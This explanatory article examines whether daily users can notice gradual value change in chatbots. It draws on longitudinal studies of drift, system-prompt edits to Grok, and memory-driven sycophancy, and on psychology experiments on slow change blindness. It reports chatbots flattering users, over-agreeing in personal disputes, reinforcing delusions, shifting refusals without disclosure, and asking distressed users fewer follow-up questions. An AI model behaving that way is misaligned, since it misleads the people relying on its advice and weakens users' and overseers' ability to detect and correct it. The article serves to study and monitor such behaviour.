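# Can users notice gradual value change in a chatbot they talk to every day?

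## What value change in a chatbot is and what noticing it requires

Many people consult the same chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, every day for work, advice or company. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that a company trains on text and can keep adjusting after people have come to rely on it. An adjustment may change the chatbot's speed or skill, but it may also change what the chatbot favours, such as which requests it turns down, how bluntly it corrects a mistake, or whose account of a quarrel it accepts. Whether a daily user would notice a slow change of that kind bears on whether users can serve as a check on the companies that run these systems.

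Suppose a café owner discusses her plans with a chatbot each week. In January she proposes a second shop, and the chatbot asks how she would pay two rents in a slow month and suggests waiting a year. In April she makes a similar proposal, and the chatbot gives a single caveat in its last paragraph. In July it approves the plan outright and offers names for the shop. No answer looks odd compared with the previous week's. A chatbot could come to behave like this in several documented ways.

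### Values when only the answers are visible

Nobody outside the company can look inside the assistant to check whether it now values the owner's good mood above her solvency, so a usable definition of value change has to be based on its answers. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study of the chatbot Claude by its maker Anthropic, defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. The researchers infer values from patterns of response and make no claim about the model's inner properties. They used Claude models to classify the answers in 308,210 conversations from one week of February 2025 by whether they supported, reframed or resisted the user's own values. Claude resisted strongly in 3.0% of conversations. In these terms, the café owner's assistant moved from reframing and mild resistance to strong support.

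Refusals are the easiest part to observe. Assessing how a chatbot weighs honesty against comfort takes more judgement. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog), Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. A chatbot that fails such checks shows sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) examined whose side a chatbot takes. They used disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and counted how often a model's answer found any fault with the person asking.

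Value change is a lasting shift in what a chatbot favours, refuses or gives weight to, as seen in its answers. The shift must be lasting because a chatbot generates each answer partly at random, so some differences are due to chance. Drift is change that builds up in small steps, within one conversation, over weeks of use or over successive updates. Some writers use the word more broadly. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), for instance, uses "version drift" for a provider delivering the same model differently and "product drift" for a provider replacing or removing the model behind a name. Either can happen overnight, so the narrower sense better suits a question about gradual change.

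### How the change gets in

The most thorough way to change a chatbot is to replace its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) tracked deepseek-chat, the name software developers use to access a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Over nineteen months, the company put ten successive releases behind that name. DeepSeek published release notes, so these were not silent updates, which are changes in behaviour that the provider does not disclose. New weights take effect all at once, as did the flattery that Willison (2025) recorded after OpenAI's April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o.

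A provider can also leave the weights alone and edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, published by the technology news site The Decoder, describes how reporters tested the system prompts that xAI had given its chatbot Grok on various dates in 2025, using the same 41 political questions for each. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, which called for "politically incorrect" answers, it named the left. By 11 July the edits had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left, according to the New York Times text quoted by FlowingData (2025). Two users, one who asked about taxes and one who asked about abortion,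 could have given opposite accounts of the same edits. Even xAI had to run a series of experiments to find which lines of its own instructions had caused a burst of unwanted posts on 8 July, according to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

Filters and routers sit around the model. A filter blocks some requests or answers, and a router decides which model handles a message. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own developer service does not. A firm that moves from one service to the other therefore gets different behaviour from the same model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) mentions an OpenAI router that shifts particularly sensitive conversations towards models that reason longer before answering. Changes to filters and routers also happen in steps,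 but a user who never raises the affected subjects won't see them.

Memory works differently because it accumulates. Many chatbots store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of everyday queries from 38 American college students and gave several models a profile distilled from each student's history. Compared with answers given without any history, over-agreement in personal advice rose by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so memory does not necessarily increase over-agreement. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) attributes much of the problem to distilling the history. Across three memory systems and five models, sycophancy was higher with extracted memories than with the plain chat history. Since a profile fills up over weeks, its influence should grow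 gradually, but this is an inference, because Jain and colleagues only compared answers with and without a finished profile.

The last route requires only a long conversation, with no update or memory. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity in simulated dialogues and found that it moved well away from the usual assistant pattern when the conversation resembled therapy or turned to the nature of AI, but only slightly in coding and writing. *ContextEcho* (2026) found larger shifts even in coding once sessions grew long. On its rubric, 17 of 23 models moved by at least 0.3 points, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone, which are not necessarily changes in values. Programs for long sessions periodically condense earlier exchanges to save space, but this did little to reset the drift, with an average change of −0.03 over 169 such events.

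*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best example of gradual change across weeks. It analysed 386 conversations in which 110 people talked weekly, for four weeks, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions. When users expressed inner distress, the estimated probability that the chatbot answered with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. All the significant trends were linear, although a curve would be hard to detect from four weekly points. The analysis is descriptive, so it cannot establish whether memory caused these trends.

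Steps and slopes are also less distinct in practice than in theory. If a company makes ten releases in nineteen months and each changes the chatbot only slightly, a daily user may experience the steps as a slope. Steps that reach users at different times can also be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a loss of quality in a coding product, not a change in values, but the same pattern applies to values. The company made three separate changes on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026, each reaching a different group of users on its own schedule, and together they looked like broad, inconsistent decline. Averaging can also make a step look like a slope. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) measured how far chatbots' scores differed between days of the same month. For the French company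 Mistral's chatbot, the gap kept widening as the days lay further apart, from 0.67 to about 1.0. This was mostly because of one system change in the middle of the month, since days further apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides of it.

Outsiders often cannot tell what caused a chatbot to change. Kirgis and colleagues compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, conducted under the same model name. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions outnumbered helpful ones roughly ten to one, and by October the ratio had reversed. The researchers could establish that the behaviour had changed, but not what OpenAI had done.

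### What a monitor has to do

To serve as a monitor, the café owner would have to perceive a difference, attribute it to the assistant, judge it unwelcome and report it.

Even perceiving a change in values is hard. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) argue in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* that people infer a model's state from the surface of its text, so a shift that leaves the tone intact gives them no signal. The assistant was as courteous in July as in January, but it no longer asked a question about rent. The decline that Chu and colleagues measured was also a drop in questions, and people do not easily notice a missing question.

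It is hard to attribute a change in approvals to the assistant, because the share of plans it approves also depends on the plans. Suppose half of the owner's plans are sound and half are risky, and the assistant approves 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the risky ones. It then approves 50% overall. If she learns from six months of criticism and 80% of her plans are now sound, approvals rise to 68% with no change in the assistant. Approvals also rise to 68% if her mix of plans stays the same but the assistant starts approving 56% of the risky ones. She can tell these cases apart only by sorting her plans into sound and risky, which is the judgement she wanted help with. Researchers can do this kind of sorting for users. Chu and colleagues recalculated their trend with the mix of users' emotional states held at its first-week level, and the decline in questions remained. They concede that people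 may still have disclosed more or less deeply within each state.

A change of topic can also look like a change in the model. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A user who switches from asking about her career to asking about her marriage will probably see more sycophancy even if the model hasn't changed.

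A chatbot's answers can also vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which a single version of a GPT model gave a different answer to the same question on 2.8% of repeats in one case and 7.0% in another. If repeats are independent, someone who asks an unchanged chatbot twenty questions they have asked before has a 43% chance of seeing at least one answer change at the lower rate, and a 77% chance at the higher.

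A user who notices a change and correctly attributes it may still welcome it. The owner, for example, may enjoy the assistant's approval and conclude that it finally understands her business. People also disagree about what counts as damage. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, saw the edits to Grok as repairing faults in its earlier answers. In the GPT-4.1 conversations, the model partly replaced follow-up questions with setting boundaries and referring people to outside help. Chu and colleagues read this as disengagement, but a cautious product manager might consider it good practice. So when users don't comment on a change, they may not have noticed it or may not have minded it.

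Finally, users need a way to report the change, and whoever receives the report must be able to tell it from routine complaints. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples led it to the faults in its coding product. But it also says that the first reports, in early March, were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that its internal tests did not at first reproduce the problem. The first of the three changes stayed in place for 34 days.

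### Hits, false alarms and d′

That remark about normal variation points to a number which accounts of what users noticed tend to omit. When a chatbot has changed, a user who reports it scores a hit, and one who does not has a miss. When it has not changed, a report is a false alarm. Signal detection theory, the standard treatment of such judgements in psychology, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

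d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The idea is that users always have some sense that the chatbot seems different, that this sense is stronger on some days than on others, and that they speak up when it passes a personal threshold. A real change shifts the whole curve upwards, and d′ is the size of that shift.

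In a hypothetical group, 30% of users report a change that happened and 10% report one that did not. The 10% false-alarm rate puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the middle of the no-change curve, so z(0.10) is −1.28. The 30% hit rate puts the same threshold 0.52 standard deviations above the middle of the change curve, so z(0.30) is −0.52. The difference, −0.52 − (−1.28), is about 0.76. The theory predicts that these users, given a changed and an unchanged chatbot side by side, would correctly pick the changed one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

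| Report a real change | Report a change that did not occur | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 1.80 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.25 |

In each of the first three rows, 30% of people "noticed" a change, but the groups' ability to detect one ranges from fairly good to no better than chance. In the last row 60% noticed, yet that group is worse at detecting change than the group in the second row. Its members are just more willing to report one. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a survey in which 30% of users say their chatbot has changed, unless someone also asks people whose chatbot stayed the same.

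The false-alarm rate also affects how likely a report is to be right. If a real change occurs in one month out of twenty, and users report a change in 30% of the months with one and 10% of the months without, then 1,000 users would make on average 15 correct reports and 95 false alarms a month. About one report in seven would be right. A provider that sees all the reports can judge better than any single user. If 100 complaints per 1,000 users is the normal monthly level, a month with 300 stands out, provided the provider knows the normal level and users are not copying one another.

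Slow change lowers d′ for a user who compares the chatbot only with its recent behaviour. Suppose the café owner's assistant shifts in equal monthly steps over six months, enough to give a d′ of 1.8 when she compares July with January. Her baseline, the earlier behaviour she compares the present with, then matters more than her attentiveness. If she compares each month only with the one before, her d′ is 0.3, and at a 10% false-alarm rate she catches the change 16% of the time. If she had saved January's answers and compared July's with them, she would catch it 70% of the time at the same false-alarm rate. Making six monthly comparisons does not make up the difference. If they are independent, she has a 66% chance of raising at least one alarm over the half-year when the assistant is changing and a 47% chance when it is not, which is equivalent to a d′ of about 0.48.

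## How chatbots' behaviour has been measured to change over time

The café owner's odds depend on assumed values for how far the assistant's answers move and how much they vary by chance when nothing has changed. Researchers estimate both by asking the same chatbots the same questions repeatedly.

### March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), one of the first attempts, compared only the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Both versions of each model were given the same tests in arithmetic, coding, medicine and opinion surveys. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

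GPT-4's apparent loss of the ability to identify prime numbers may have been only a change in behaviour, and the study's own breakdown supports this interpretation. Half of the 1,000 numbers tested were prime, and the June version called nearly 99% of all the numbers composite. A program that gives the same answer every time scores about 50% on such a test, regardless of its ability. The March version followed the instruction to reason step by step and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version skipped the reasoning and wrote about four. A different prompt might have brought the reasoning back. The coding test had a similar weakness because it passed only programs that ran exactly as delivered, and both models made more formatting mistakes in June.

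The objection is weaker for values, because there the behaviour itself is of interest. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 answered sensitive questions and opinion surveys less often in June, which is a change whether or not the model could have answered them. But comparing two dates doesn't show how much answers vary from day to day.

### The same questions, twice a day for a month

For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Oleg Vasilyev measured how much chatbots' judgments varied by giving the same two lists to five chatbot set-ups twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The set-ups were Mistral's chatbot, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. The chatbots scored 40 actions of the last four US administrations from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 hypothetical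 reforms from 1 to 5. They also stated their confidence and gave a short reason. Vasilyev used the consumer interfaces and started a new temporary chat each time so that memory of earlier chats would not affect the answers.

The study defines drift over d days as the average gap between the scores that a chatbot gives the same item d days apart:

drift(d) = mean of |score on day t + d − score on day t|

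The mean covers every item, every pair of days d days apart, and every pairing of the two daily runs. When d = 0, the formula compares the two runs from the same day. These runs were done back to back with identical prompts, so the difference between them is a good estimate of chance variation.

For the presidential actions, the same-day gap was 0.27 to 0.39 points for Gemini and the Claude set-ups, and 0.55 for Mistral. Waiting one day added 0.08 to 0.20 points. A day's news could hardly change a judgement of a law from 2010, so Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order of the list, which changed daily. The gap then grew slowly, rising by another 0.06 to 0.14 points between a 1-day and a 25-day wait, except for Mistral.

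After 25 days, a typical verdict from Gemini or Claude differed from the earlier one by 0.46 to 0.62 points, and most of that difference would have appeared by the next day. Two different chatbots asked on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so waiting 25 days changed a judgment less than switching chatbots did. There were two exceptions. The two Opus settings differed by only 0.38 points, and Mistral's verdicts changed more over time than they differed from the other chatbots' verdicts, because its system changed partway through.

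This measure is poor at revealing small shifts in one direction, because chance variation partly hides them. If chance alone produces gaps that average 0.5 and follow a bell curve, moving every score by 0.4 in the same direction raises the average gap only to 0.6. The slow growth that Vasilyev found could therefore reflect a shift several times its size. Daily averages over all the items are more sensitive, because chance errors largely cancel while a common shift remains.

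### Three dated shifts

Daily averages showed three changes. Vasilyev used a permutation test to check whether each could be due to chance. The test compares the averages of two groups of days, such as those before and after a suspected change. It then reassigns the days to the two groups at random many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large. If that almost never happens, chance is a poor explanation for the original difference.

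Mistral's chatbot changed on 27 September, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a redesigned interface. The average size of its scores for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. A permutation test alone could not show that the change was sudden, because a gradual change would also make early days differ from late ones. The day-by-day record showed that it was sudden, because on five of the eight quantities Vasilyev compared, the range of daily values after the switch did not overlap the range before it. Mistral's release notes mentioned a phased migration, but on screen the change appeared mainly as a renamed option.

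A user who asked about the same presidential action before and after the switch would have seen the verdict shift by about 0.7 points, hardly more than the average difference of 0.66 points between two same-day runs before the switch. The comments were a better clue, as they had grown from about 31 characters to 90. A user might well have noticed that the chatbot had become wordier without realising that its verdicts had become milder.

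Claude Sonnet 5 behaved differently on six days, 18–21 and 23–24 September. Vasilyev asked it daily for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. It usually answered January 2026, but on those six days it answered August. Its comments were also 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested and their effects as smaller (3.41 against 3.67). Only about 0.04% of the 475,020 ways to pick six of the 29 days compared gave a difference that large in the reform scores. Sonnet returned to its usual answers on 22 September. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

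The change in Claude Opus 5 was the hardest to see. On five days between 15 and 21 September, its verdicts moved towards neutral at both effort settings. The share of zero scores, normally no more than 2.5%, rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other, and words of doubt such as "contested" became about twice as common. Vasilyev had picked out these days by looking at the data, so testing them against the rest would have been circular. The test instead split the month at 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and the episode ended. This split put four ordinary days among the unusual ones, but 11 of 12 quantities still differed significantly. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 showed no revision during the month, the comments kept their usual length, and the model reported the same cutoff throughout.

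Neither Claude episode lasted, so neither is a value change in the strict sense. Both would still complicate monitoring, because a user who asked again during that week could notice a real difference and wrongly conclude that it was permanent.

### Political answers over months and model versions

Detecting a slow political shift takes more than a month of data. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) queried twelve models almost daily from July to November 2024, using more than 12,000 questions. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far that list was from the average for the same question. To rule out campaign news as a cause of any changes, they looked at models without internet access and at questions whose answers should not depend on recent events.

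Cen and colleagues saw chatbots' answers shift abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October shift has a known cause: the name "GPT-4o" began to point to OpenAI's August version of the model instead of the May one. The 3 September shift appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once. Rival companies seldom update on the same day, so the cause may have been how the questions reached the models. That shift was slight. Before it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically responded to requests to predict vote shares by first saying that an accurate prediction was impossible, and afterwards it typically began with an apology. The researchers also saw gradual drift, and irregular variation that persisted with the models' randomness setting at zero.

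*Changing Tunes* (2026) tracked how models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed broadly neutral but moved slightly to the right, more on some topics than others, and the models hedged more over time. The shifts often coincided with new releases.

Two comparisons of successive OpenAI models found that their answers had moved to the right. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, collected 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and found the newer models less left-leaning. *“Turning right”?* (2025) reports a statistically significant move to the right over more than 3,000 tests of ChatGPT versions, though every version stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the political map. A shift can therefore be real and consistent over years without moving a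 chatbot across any line that a user would recognise, such as the one between left and right.

Refusals can change much faster. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and recorded when they refused. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse substantially more passages about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 started refusing passages about medication abortion, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill on the subject. OpenAI announced neither change. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, report that the abortion refusals had returned to their usual level a week later. They caution that such coincidences do not establish a cause. Overall refusal rates in Dai and colleagues' study ranged from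 1.2% to 3.9%, so a user would have had to ask about an affected subject at the right time to notice a change.

A user who suspected a change often could not go back to the earlier version to check. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 from July, and finds that the two releases differed in which users they gave a view to. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question and to the first follow-up that pressed it for a view. When pressed a second time, it gave one mainly to users who had presented themselves as liberal. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because the researcher had kept the February conversations.

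### Change within one person's conversations

The studies so far excluded each user's history, which a daily user's chatbot takes into account. Chu and colleagues analysed four weeks of GPT-4.1 conversations, which are closer to ordinary use. They used a language model to sort each user message into one of five states, including distress with an outside cause, inner distress and requests for help, and each reply into one of seven kinds. Checked against human annotators, the model found about 80% of the follow-up questions and was right about 80% of the time when it applied that label.

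The researchers then estimated how likely each kind of reply was in each state, using inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers which actions a system favours from the choices it makes. They did this separately for each week and repeated it on 1,000 random resamples of the conversations to see how much the trends depended on chance. The probability of a follow-up question fell by 0.083 a week when users described inner distress and by 0.065 a week when they described distress with an outside cause. Those slopes amount to drops of about 25 and 20 percentage points from the first week to the fourth. For inner distress, the probability that the chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere rose by 0.037 a week. Pushback accounted for only 8% of the overall growth in this category of replies.

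The share of all replies that were follow-up questions fell by 6.2 percentage points. A change in the troubles users brought does not appear to explain the fall, which was 6.3 points when recalculated with the mix of users' states held at its first-week level. That mix had barely changed by the fourth week. A permutation test gave p = 0.58, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time.

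The evidence is weaker for inner distress, although its estimated slope was the steepest. In a simpler analysis that counted replies and allowed for differences between users, the decline was clear for distress with an outside cause (−0.093 a week). For inner distress it was −0.056 a week and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.109). The analysis also cannot rule out a harmless explanation, which is that a chatbot with a memory of earlier sessions has less need to ask because it already has some of the answers.

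The change was small for the user. An average conversation contained about nineteen chatbot replies, so a fall of 6.2 percentage points means roughly one fewer question per conversation by the fourth week.

Jain and colleagues, at MIT and Penn State, found larger effects when they tested advice on ten Reddit disputes. Other Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten, so an answer that found no fault counted as over-agreement. Each of five models answered with no history, with unrelated conversations of similar length, with the real two-week history of one of 38 participants, and with a memory profile drawn from that history. Four of the five models agreed with the person asking more often when given at least one kind of user history. The changes below are in percentage points.

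| Model | Found no fault, without history | Change with full history | Change with stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The stored profile had the largest effect in three models, although it contained less information than the history it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this was due to the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile. Unrelated text also raised agreement, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Jain concludes in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because the researchers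 had to leave out the 38% of real histories with which it produced gibberish. They also built the profiles with their own simple method, because companies do not give outsiders access to their memory systems, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a commercial chatbot.

The results were different for political explanations. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain possible government policies and had participants rate how closely each explanation matched their own views. Chat history by itself made no significant difference. Explanations moved towards a participant's views only where the model could infer those views accurately, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. When participants saw explanations written with and without history side by side, they rated the two differently in 48% of cases. The false-alarm rate is unknown because participants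 did not rate pairs in which both explanations were written without history, some of which would also have differed by chance.

### Steps and slopes

How often researchers measure a chatbot partly determines whether a change looks sudden or gradual. When they asked questions daily, most of the identifiable changes were sudden. Mistral's verdicts changed overnight and stayed changed, as did GPT-4o's answers in October 2024. The episodes in Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 began and ended abruptly, and GPT-5's abortion refusals rose and fell within about a week. The rightward movement over 36 weeks looks gradual overall, but it tended to coincide with releases, which suggests a series of small steps. Chen and colleagues compared two versions, and Jain and colleagues compared answers with and without a finished history, so neither study could show how the change developed.

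On the available evidence, two changes were gradual. Vasilyev found that drift grew slowly in the chatbots whose systems stayed mostly the same, by at most 0.14 points on an eleven-point scale over more than three weeks. GPT-4.1 came to ask fewer follow-up questions, but the number fell by less than half a question per conversation from one week to the next. Its users therefore had no day on which its answers differed markedly from the previous day's, as they would have after a sudden change.

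## Laboratory experiments on changes too slow to see

When a chatbot asks slightly fewer questions each week, its users never see the change happen. Psychologists have studied similar changes in the laboratory, mostly by altering pictures so gradually that no single moment stands out. Their experiments measure how much can change in front of people without their noticing, and some also test why they miss it.

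### With and without a distraction

Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change in something one is looking at. In its classic form, something such as a blink, a film cut or a blank screen hides the moment of change. *The hazards of perception* (Gunnell, Kunar and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known demonstration, from 1998. An experimenter began a conversation with a pedestrian, workmen carried a door between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place behind it. Only half of the pedestrians noticed that they were talking to someone else.

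Gunnell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants confidently predicted that they would see certain changes that few people saw when tested. This overconfidence matters for monitoring because a user who trusts herself to notice a change has little reason to keep records.

A sudden change normally causes a flicker or movement that draws the eye, but the door blocked the pedestrians' view of it. In slow change blindness nothing blocks the view, but the scene changes too gradually to produce a flicker. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) compared the two forms directly. Viewers watched 12-second films in which one photograph dissolved into an altered version of itself. In some films an object appeared or disappeared, and in others one changed colour. Viewers knew which type of change to look for and clicked where they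 thought it had happened. Other viewers saw the same pairs as still pictures, either with a quarter-second blank between them or with no blank. A further group saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what the researchers might change.

| Change | Gradual, over 12 seconds | Sudden, behind a blank | Sudden, no blank | Guesses from one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 64% | 57% | 97% | 16% |
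| Object changes colour | 31% | 41% | 92% | 20% |

Almost everyone saw the changes when they happened suddenly in plain view, so the changes were large enough to see. For objects that appeared or disappeared, the difference between gradual and hidden changes could have been due to chance. Gradual colour changes were harder to find than hidden ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Lucky guesses also inflate the detection rates. If viewers who saw nothing clicked as accurately as the guessers, about 14% of the gradual colour changes and about 26% of the hidden ones were actually seen.

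Simons and colleagues suspected that viewers were better at noticing objects appearing or disappearing than colour changes because a half-faded chimney looks odd, whereas a car looks plausible in every intermediate colour. The change in the café owner's assistant is more like the car's. Its April answer, with a single caveat, was ordinary and could have looked strange only in comparison with January.

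### How much people miss

Meaningful changes are somewhat easier to notice. David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006), in *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, slowly altered the emotion on a face in a realistic scene. Only 15% of viewers noticed within a single trial, about a third of the rate seen when a disruption hid the change. Viewers noticed the changes in expression significantly more often than colour changes in other objects in the same scene.

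The largest set of measurements comes from *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024). Each of 923 people watched one 20-second cartoon scene in which a large central object or surface changed colour over 16 seconds. The scene also contained one to three quick changes, each lasting a second. The researchers told viewers to look for changes and then asked them to describe any they had seen. Viewers reported 44% of the quick changes, but only 12% of viewers reported the slow one. Detection depended on how much the colour changed. Hardly anyone noticed yellow turning to orange, while about a quarter noticed blue turning to yellow.

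Similarity between the colours does not explain the low figures. When the researchers took three yellow-to-orange scenes in which no one had noticed the slow change and made the same change quickly, nearly 80% of a new group reported it. Distraction by the quick changes does not explain the figures either, because in a version without quick changes, 58 people watched three scenes each and reported 4 of the 174 slow changes.

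Those films ran continuously, whereas a person meets a chatbot in separate sessions. Two experiments with separate views come closer to that pattern. In *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, Hollingworth and Henderson (2004) rotated the viewpoint of a scene one degree at a time, with a brief blank before each new view. Participants often accepted a considerably different view as an unchanged continuation of the first. Half of them had still noticed nothing after 48 degrees, according to a summary in *Action blindness in response to gradual changes* (Berberian, Chambaron-Ginhac and Cleeremans, 2010). This design combines the two forms of blindness, because each blank hides one small step but nothing prevents a viewer from noticing the accumulated difference.

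Berberian and colleagues then ran a slower version that required participants to study each view closely. Students looked at a pattern of twelve dots for five seconds and reproduced it from memory with a mouse. They did this 16 times in a session of about 40 minutes. For one group of 15, the pattern turned two degrees each time, although the researchers had said it would stay the same. By the end it had turned 30 degrees, and 11 of the 15 reported nothing unusual. When the researchers showed them the first pattern followed directly by the last, all 15 saw a difference. The students who had missed the slow change were about as sure of which pattern they had seen as the students whose pattern had never moved, so they could not tell from their confidence that they had missed anything.

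### Voices

Experiments on voices are closer to conversation. In *When less is heard than meets the ear* (2011), Fenn, Shintel and colleagues telephoned people and had a different experimenter take over partway through the call. Participants rarely noticed the change, though they did better when asked to listen for one. Memory tests suggested that they had retained only a coarse impression of either voice.

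That swap was sudden, but Neuhoff, Wayand and colleagues (2015) tested a gradual change in *Slow change deafness*. They played continuous speech whose pitch slowly shifted by three semitones, the distance from C to E flat on a piano, and nearly half of the listeners failed to notice. Listeners were much better at detecting the change when they were told that the pitch might change, and larger shifts were easier to hear.

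Slow change blindness therefore has a counterpart in hearing. But a listener can ignore pitch and follow the meaning, while a chatbot's values affect what it recommends, which is usually what its user is reading for. Still, the café owner reads for advice about a shop, and she may care as little about how strict that advice is compared with January's as she does about the pitch of a caller's voice.

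### Why people miss slow changes

To notice a change by comparison, a viewer has to store the earlier state, keep it intact as new information arrives, perceive the present state accurately, and compare the two. Researchers have proposed a failure at each of these steps to explain why people miss changes.

Coherence theory, which *Detecting Unidentified Changes* summarises, holds that people form a stable representation only of the parts of a scene they attend to, so they have nothing to compare a change elsewhere with. This cannot fully explain why people miss slow changes. When Hollingworth and Henderson returned a scene to its starting view in one step, participants who had missed its slow rotation reliably noticed the jump, so they must have stored something about the scene.

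**The earlier state is overwritten.** However, those participants had stored the rotated scene. If each new view replaces the one before it, memory always roughly matches the present, and the original view looks odd when it returns. The dot experiment supports this account. Reproductions by students who believed the pattern was constant turned by 23 degrees on average, compared with less than one degree in the group whose pattern stayed still. Students who noticed the change turned their reproductions about as far as those who did not. People can thus adapt their behavior to a change without being able to report it.

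In classic change blindness, people sometimes remember both the earlier and the later state but don't compare them, so they miss the difference. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) tested whether this also explains why people miss slow changes. After a 20-second video like those described above, they briefly covered the picture and then showed a version of it. Viewers said whether the coloured area matched what they had seen just before the cover appeared. The cover was either plain grey, which left their brief visual memory intact, or a busy cartoon, which erased it.

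After the grey cover, viewers accepted the final colour more often than the initial one, so their brief memory had updated as the colour changed. After the cartoon, they accepted the initial and final colours about equally often but usually rejected a very different colour. In a further experiment, 308 people watched scenes whose main colour did not change. After the cartoon, they were about as likely to accept a similar colour that had never appeared as the one they had seen for 20 seconds. The precise memory was too brief to preserve the start of the change, while the one that lasted was too vague to distinguish the start from the end. Frey and colleagues conclude that comparing the two memories might not have revealed the change.

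They also propose a test. If vague memory is the problem, people should notice a slow change between colours that even a vague memory can tell apart, such as purple and orange. The earlier colour videos included that change, and at most about a quarter of viewers noticed it. A failure to compare may explain some misses after all. But nobody tested those viewers' memories, and vague memory remains a good explanation for missed changes between similar colours.

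Serial dependence is a bias that makes what people see now look more like what they saw a moment ago. If it acted continuously, it would hide a slow change by making each new state look like the last. Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, showed each participant a cartoon couch that slowly changed colour for a random time of up to 40 seconds, then asked what colour it was. Because the change stopped at different points for different participants, their combined answers traced how the couch looked throughout the change.

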